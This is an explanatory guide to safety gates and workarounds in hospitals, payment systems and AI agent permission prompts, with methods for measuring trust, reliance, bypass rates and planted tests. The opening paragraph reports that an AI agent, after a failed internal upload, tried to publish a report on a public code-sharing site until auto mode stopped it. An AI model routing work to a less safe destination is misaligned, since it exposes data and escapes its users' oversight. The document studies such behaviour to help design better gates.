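AI agents can get round obstacles in a similar way. Anthropic describes a case inside the company in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode stopped it and prompted the user to decide what to do. No gate had blocked the first upload, but its failure still led Claude to try a less safe destination.

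### What each workaround leaves in the records

Barcode scanners log every alert and override, so their logs reveal some workarounds but not others. Koppel and colleagues found that nurses at four US hospitals overrode the scanner for 10.3 per cent of the medications they recorded in one month. But some nurses had also stuck spare copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes, carts and supply cupboards. Scanning one of those copies looks like a normal scan in the log, although it doesn't prove that the nurse was beside the right patient.

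Direct observation catches more than logs do, including behaviour that never produces an override. In *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), trained observers accompanied 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals and saw at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 drug administrations. The gap between 10 and 63 per cent doesn't measure what logs miss, because the hospitals, software and definitions all differed.

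The following signs are inferences from these cases, and each has an innocent explanation that someone should rule out:

| Workaround | Trace it may leave | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing the alarm | Detections continue, but the alarm no longer sounds | Maintenance, or a room where smoke is normal |
| Granting blanket permission | A broad new rule, or a sudden drop in prompts | The agent is working in an isolated environment |
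| Approving without reading | Equally fast answers to routine and unusual requests | The user had already read the command elsewhere |
| Moving to another tool | Less traffic through the gate, but just as much finished work | The work itself has changed |

Response time is most useful for comparing how someone handles different requests. A developer who approves a familiar test in one second may simply recognise it. She is probably reading the requests that matter if she takes 12 seconds over a request to delete files, but probably not if she takes one second over that too.

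To find work that bypasses a gate, a company needs to compare the gate's log with a separate record. If the bank statement lists 1,000 supplier payments and the payment gate checked 820, then 180 went by another route. The gate's log alone wouldn't reveal this, because it would contain only 820 normal entries. The comparison won't find a document pasted into a personal AI account, because no second record exists. To learn about that kind of use, the company has to ask people what tools they use and make it safe for them to answer.

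### Telling a bad gate from a careless user

The number of people who use a workaround is a good first clue to its cause. If 35 of 40 clerks skip the same check, retraining them one by one is unlikely to help. If one clerk skips it while colleagues with the same work don't, her own habits are more likely to be the cause. The comparison has to be fair, because one clerk may handle all the foreign suppliers or have the slowest computer.

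Workload and time of day also help predict workarounds. In the Dutch hospitals, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high when nurses had six or more patients each as when they had five or fewer. If the nurses with fewer patients used a workaround half the time, the busier ones would use one about 85 per cent of the time. The odds were also 3.6 times as high in the late evening round as in the early morning round. Nurses' experience was not significantly associated with workarounds.

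That pattern suggests that staff were more rushed than careless. It isn't proof, because the four hospitals differed in both average staffing and software, so some of the apparent effect of workload may have come from a scanner that was harder to use.

The right remedy for a workaround depends on why people use it. Kirlappos and colleagues list three reasons: people don't know about the rule or the risk, complying is too burdensome, or complying is impossible. Training addresses only the first. In the US hospitals, scanner batteries died, wristbands got wet, and a label reminding staff to scan the barcode sometimes covered it. One hospital group responded by replacing the batteries in all its machines.

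Asking users to record a reason helps, but people tend to choose whichever reason is quickest or safest for them. In the US log, nurses attributed about 77 per cent of medication overrides to unspecified scanning failures. They recorded seeing no need to scan for only three of nearly 32,000 overrides, a reason few would admit in writing. A manager could test the stated reasons by collecting 50 packages that nurses had logged as unreadable and scanning them. If most scan at the first attempt, the barcode wasn't the problem, and the manager should check the scanners and the workload next.

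She should also review a sample of the bypassed cases to see whether people were right to bypass the gate, as researchers did with hospital drug alerts. If they usually were, the gate's rules need to change. Punishing the first person who admits to a workaround would make all this harder, because others would learn to hide theirs. Once the gate is quick and usually right, if a user keeps skipping it when colleagues in the same position don't, that user's manager should deal with it.

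### Exceptions that compete with a workaround

Every gate will sometimes stop legitimate work, so people need an approved way to continue. Koppel and colleagues argue that, with rare exceptions, following a policy should be easier than working around it. An access request that takes four months fails that standard, because borrowing a colleague's password is easier.

Suppose the payment gate holds every invoice from a supplier that has changed banks. The clerk might ask her manager to switch off the bank-details check altogether. A better gate would offer her a limited exception on the same screen as the hold:

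> Release payments to Harlow Timber, up to $5,000 in total, until Friday.
>
> Reason: I phoned the supplier on the number in our records.

The software adds her name and the time. Naming the supplier and setting a limit reduce the damage if she is wrong, and a reviewer can check the reason. Large amounts could need a second person, who would have only one unusual case to read.

The end date stops exceptions from piling up. If a firm grants five a week and none expires, it will have 260 after a year, and nobody will remember what most of them were for. If each lasts two weeks, about ten will be open at any time, few enough for one person to review. On a drilling rig, the crew could inhibit the welding shop's smoke detector until the end of a job, after which it would work again without anyone having to remember to restore it. The Cursor user could have lifted delete protection only for the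 duplicate files and only for that session.

An AI agent's prompts can offer the same middle course. A user who can only allow an action once or for ever will eventually choose "for ever". Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS lets users refine its access rules while the agent works, and logs their decisions for later review. On 112 routine tasks, it needed fewer user interactions than the existing approach and had the same 99 per cent success rate. Developers seem to want such features. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58 per cent asked for lasting records of what agents do and 56 per cent for finer control over permissions.

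A designer can also use recorded exceptions to find where the gate is wrong. If ten clerks request the same exception in a month, the rule probably needs to change. The multinational's employees were willing to report problems and suggest solutions, but had no effective way to do so. An exception log could provide one, as long as someone with the authority to change the gate reads it.

None of these studies tested whether expiring exceptions reduce workarounds. The exceptions could fail if, for example, everyone gives "urgent" as the reason and every request is approved, which would amount to blanket permission with a delay. Reviewers should therefore check a few of the stated reasons each week, for instance by phoning Harlow Timber. Some actions should never qualify for an exception, such as sending customers' passwords to an outside service, whatever the deadline. The gate should block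 these immediately and show the approved way to do the job, because a user who is left waiting may find her own workaround.

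## Measuring whether a gate is trusted for good reason

People can send every action through a gate and still accept its mistakes, so a lack of workarounds doesn't show that they use it well. A company can ask people what they think of the gate, measure what they do with its decisions, or test them on cases with known answers.

### What trust questionnaires ask

The most widely used questionnaire comes from *Foundations for an empirically determined scale of trust in automated systems* (2000), by Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements, such as "I am wary of the system", express distrust, and the other seven, such as "The system is dependable", express trust. Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, so researchers often reverse the five distrust ratings and average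 all 12.

*Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the survey, which at least 100 reports had used unaltered, skews towards positive ratings. An average of 5 out of 7 is therefore weak evidence that staff trust a gate. Comparing two scores from the survey is safer, since the skew should affect both.

The HRI Scale Database scores the Jian scale at 46 per cent on a checklist of good practice, partly because the original paper neither defines trust nor reports any test of reliability or validity. A later questionnaire with a similar name does define trust and scores 62 per cent in the same database (*Trust in Automation (TiA)*, 2025).

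Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2025), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested the Jian scale on AI with 1,485 people. Each person watched one video of an automated car and one of a chatbot, with one system behaving well and the other badly. A single trust score fitted the answers poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one measure of fit still missed the limit the researchers had set.

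Separate scores for trust and distrust can also be more useful. A clerk new to the payment gate may report little trust because she knows nothing about it. Another may report equally little because it has held ten of her good invoices. Only the second should score high on distrust, and only her answers suggest a fault in the gate. But Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that part of the split between trust and distrust could arise because people respond differently to negative wording.

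*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) is more favorable to the original scale. It used a single average score in two studies of 270 people each and concluded that the scale is valid for AI. It also offers a three-statement version, which covers whether the user is confident in the system, finds it reliable and can trust it. This version is short enough to use every week, but it drops every distrust statement, so it can't distinguish between the two clerks. Its scores predicted whether people intended to follow an AI's recommendations in a written scenario, but the study didn't test whether they would actually follow them.

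### What people report and what they do

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory compared reported trust with behaviour in a flight simulation. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) had 17 military aviators complete four trials of about five minutes, simultaneously tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring systems and handling communications. Automation could take over any of these tasks, and was 70 per cent reliable in two trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two. The aviators could switch it on whenever they liked, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance slipped.

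Participants answered questions about their general trust in automation beforehand and filled in the Jian scale after each trial. Neither score predicted how long they used the automation, whether they switched it on unprompted, or whether they followed a prompt. How much they used the automation didn't depend on its reliability either.

The type of task had a much clearer effect. Each task came up 68 times across the trials. The aviators delegated resource management to the automation 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24. Workload predicted whether they followed prompts, with an average rating of 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't.

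Switching the automation on unprompted was more strongly linked to prolonged use than following a prompt was. Ranes and colleagues recommend designs that leave operators free to choose. The study supports this only indirectly, because every aviator was free to choose. Prompts also appeared only after performance had slipped, which may have left the automation less time to run.

With only 17 people, the study could have missed a moderate link between trust and behaviour. Even a correlation of exactly zero between general trust and use in this sample would have had a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.48 to 0.48. But a wider review by Patton and Wickens (2024), *The relationship of trust and dependence*, also found that the correlation across people was quite low on average. Making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence on the system.

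In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people depended more on automation as it improved and less as it got worse, but their trust ratings did not change. A firm that measured only trust ratings would have missed the change in how much people depended on the automation.

Self-confidence may explain part of the gap. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that people in a simulated warehouse used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Two clerks who trust the gate equally may therefore treat it differently if one is more confident that she can spot forged invoices herself.

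Trust ratings sometimes predict behaviour. Drzakowski found that trust affected whether 253 students used and monitored an automatic screener in a simulated baggage check. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* found a correlation of 0.31 between earlier trust and reliance, which accounts for about a tenth of the differences in reliance between people. It found no significant link between earlier trust and compliance.

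### When trust carries the effect of false alarms

False alarms could make users comply less by lowering their trust, or users could trust the system as much as before but decide that its alarms aren't worth answering. A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step such as trust.

In *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, Chancey and Handley (2016) applied this method to 88 people who flew a simulated aircraft while responding to a warning system. The system was right 90 or 60 per cent of the time. For some people its errors were mostly false alarms, and for others they were mostly misses. A higher rate of false alarms reduced compliance, partly through its effect on trust. A higher rate of misses reduced reliance, but the evidence suggested that trust played no role in that effect.

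Chancey and Handley also asked participants about performance, process and purpose, the three grounds of trust in Lee and See's account. Individual grounds mediated the effect of false alarms only in the group that faced a higher risk. Chancey's *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016), a dissertation on the same experiment, found that the chain of effects began with beliefs about the system's performance.

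An earlier experiment found no such role for trust. Wiczorek and Manzey, in *Is Operators’ Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, had 56 people respond to alarms in a simulated chemical plant without being able to check whether the alarms were true. How often people responded depended on the share of alarms they believed to be true, and their trust ratings explained nothing further. The ratings were lowest when half the alarms were true, and higher when only 10 per cent were. People may have been rating how predictable the alarms were, since an alarm that is nearly always wrong is easy to predict.

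The results may disagree because that experiment used a single rating for trust in alarms, while Chancey and Handley asked separately about the grounds for that trust. A trust survey could therefore help a firm understand why staff have stopped complying after a run of false alarms, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. It is less likely to explain why staff do or don't check the cases that the gate passes.

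### Measures of behaviour

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure whether people depended on AI appropriately. The most common measure was the accuracy of the final decision, used in 16 studies. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they should have. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of measuring how often people switch to the AI's answer and how far they move towards it.

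At a gate, five measures together give a fuller picture:

- Acceptance of correct decisions = correct decisions accepted / all correct decisions
- Acceptance of wrong decisions = wrong decisions accepted / all wrong decisions
- Share of overrides that were right = wrong decisions overridden / all overrides
- Time per decision = median time from the gate's message to the person's answer
- Bypass rate = actions that avoided the gate / all actions it should have checked

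A company should calculate the first three measures separately for cases where the gate raises an alarm and cases where it doesn't, because the consequences of wrongly trusting it differ. A clerk who accepts a wrong hold delays payment to an honest supplier, while accepting a wrong pass means paying a thief.

The median response time is a better measure than the average because one coffee break can distort the average. If a clerk answers nine requests in four seconds each and leaves a tenth open for ten minutes, her average is about 64 seconds and her median is four. A long response time doesn't prove that she checked anything, so it also helps to log whether she opened the supporting evidence. Schuler counts such cross-checking as a separate behaviour from compliance and reliance.

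Measuring the bypass rate requires a second record, such as a bank statement, because the other four measures cover only actions that went through the gate.

### Two gates with the same acceptance rate

Suppose two firms use gates that recommend paying or rejecting each invoice, and clerks make the final decision. Each gate makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 900 are correct. Clerks at both firms accept 90 per cent of all the recommendations. At firm A they study the doubtful invoices, while at firm B they override one recommendation in ten at random.

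| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 880 | 810 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 80 | 10 |
| **Overall acceptance rate** | 90% | 90% |
| Acceptance of correct recommendations | 98% | 90% |
| Acceptance of wrong recommendations | 20% | 90% |
| Share of overrides that were right | 80% | 10% |
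| Final decisions that were right | 96% | 82% |

Firm B's clerks lack resolution because they are as likely to accept a wrong recommendation as a correct one. They make results worse, since following the gate every time would have been right in 90 per cent of cases. Their acceptance rate exactly matches the gate's accuracy, which could be mistaken for calibrated trust.

The acceptance rate for correct recommendations divided by the rate for wrong ones is 4.9 at firm A and 1 at firm B. At a ratio of 1, you can't tell from a person's acceptance whether the gate was right. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a similar ratio for language models.

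The gate's log would show 900 acceptances and 100 overrides at both firms. Someone has to review individual cases to tell the firms apart, as researchers did for hospital drug alerts. Checking the 100 overrides would quickly reveal the difference, but it wouldn't find the wrong recommendations that clerks accepted. A random sample of 100 acceptances would contain about two wrong recommendations at firm A and ten at firm B.

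Even a correct acceptance may owe nothing to the gate, because the clerk might have reached the same answer alone. Researchers deal with this by asking people to decide first, then showing them the advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the formulas for two measures that use only cases where one of the two was right at first:

- Relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected to match the AI / all wrong first answers where the AI was right
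- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected a first answer. Most gates don't collect one, so a firm would need a separate trial to calculate these measures. Twenty of the 22 also tested novices, whose results may not apply to experienced clerks.

### Planted test cases

Some errors are too rare to find by random sampling. If one in 1,000 invoices that the payment gate passes is forged, a sample of 100 will usually contain none. The firm can instead plant a forged invoice, let the gate pass it, and record whether the clerk stops it. Anthropic tested approval prompts on 1,053 people this way, using planted commands. The firm rarely needs to plant wrong holds, because a gate against rare dangers produces plenty of real ones to review.

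The number of tests needed for a 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly

3.84 × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / margin²,

where the margin is half the width of the interval. If the firm expects clerks to catch 80 per cent and wants a margin of 10 percentage points, it needs about 61 tests. A margin of five points takes about 246. Slightly more exact intervals for the same catch rate are:

| Planted cases | Caught | Plausible range for the true catch rate |
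|---|---|---|
| 20 | 16 | 58–92% |
| 50 | 40 | 67–89% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |
| 200 | 160 | 74–85% |
| 400 | 320 | 76–84% |

Even if clerks catch all 30 planted cases, their true miss rate could be almost 10 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent would take about 300 planted cases with no misses.

These numbers are better for assessing a department than an individual. If 40 clerks get five tests each in a year, the firm has 200 results to pool. But a clerk who catches three of her five could have a true catch rate anywhere from 23 to 88 per cent, so the firm can't use her score to judge her. Results from the same person also tend to be similar, which makes the pooled estimate less precise than it appears in the table.

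Planted cases must stay rare because people find a larger share of targets when targets are common. If the 40 clerks each handle 200 invoices a day, they see about two million a year, including 2,000 real forgeries. Adding 200 tests raises the number of forgeries by a tenth. A firm with one clerk would see about 50 real forgeries a year, so 200 tests would make forgeries five times as common and probably make her look more vigilant than she normally is. Such a firm should run fewer tests and accept a wider interval.

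The cases should also resemble dangers that the gate could miss. Past frauds and near misses are good models. An invoice with an obviously fake supplier name would test only whether clerks can catch an obvious forgery.

### Deceiving staff

A planted case deceives someone at work. Asking her to agree to a particular test would spoil it, but she can agree to the testing programme as a whole. The firm should tell staff that tests happen, what they generally look like and who sees the results. This may make people more careful, but if the tests continue, the extra care becomes part of normal work, so the results still reflect how people normally work.

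The firm should promise not to punish anyone for failing a test, and should keep individual results from managers. Otherwise clerks may hold up good invoices to protect themselves.

It should also reveal each test soon afterwards. Scharowski and colleagues told their participants at the end that the videos were staged. At a gate, revealing the test also protects trust, because a clerk who believes the gate really passed a forgery will trust it less than it deserves.

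The test should cause no harm, whatever she decides. The software must stop the planted payment even if she approves it, and the invoice should name an invented supplier so that she doesn't accuse a real one of fraud. In a hospital, a planted drug order could distract a nurse from a patient, so it is better to run the test in a simulation. Ranes and colleagues needed approval from a review board before they could test their aviators. A company could ask someone outside the gate's own team to approve each batch of tests.

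### A release checklist

Before release, the gate's owner should:

1. Run the gate silently on real work, without blocking anything, and count how many alarms it would raise each day and what share would be true.
2. Give real users a mixture of correct and wrong gate decisions, and report how often they accept each kind.
3. Compare their results with those of the gate alone and of people working without it.
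4. Time a proper check, and make sure staff can spare that time at the busiest hour.
5. Provide a quick, approved way past a wrong block, with an end date.
6. Find a second record that will reveal how many actions bypass the gate.
7. Write down which results would lead to a redesign, and name someone with the authority to order it.

The last step should come before anyone has results to defend. After release, these signs should prompt a redesign:

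| Sign | Likely problem | What to change first |
|---|---|---|
| People accept wrong decisions about as often as correct ones | They can't tell them apart, or have stopped trying | Show evidence they can check quickly, or stop asking them |
| Overrides are frequent and mostly right | The gate raises too many false alarms | The rule or threshold |
| Overrides are frequent and mostly wrong | People misunderstand the gate or distrust it too much | The message, and what people know about its record |
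| People answer risky requests as fast as routine ones | Prompts are too frequent | The number of prompts |
| The bypass rate keeps rising | The gate is too slow or blocks legitimate work | The delay, or the way to get an exception |
| The catch rate on planted cases falls below the agreed limit | People rely too much on the gate's silence | Add a second check for the most costly cases |

A single serious miss isn't on the list because even a well-designed gate will miss some dangers. The firm should investigate the miss, but if it lowers the threshold after every one, false alarms will increase until staff have good reason to ignore them.
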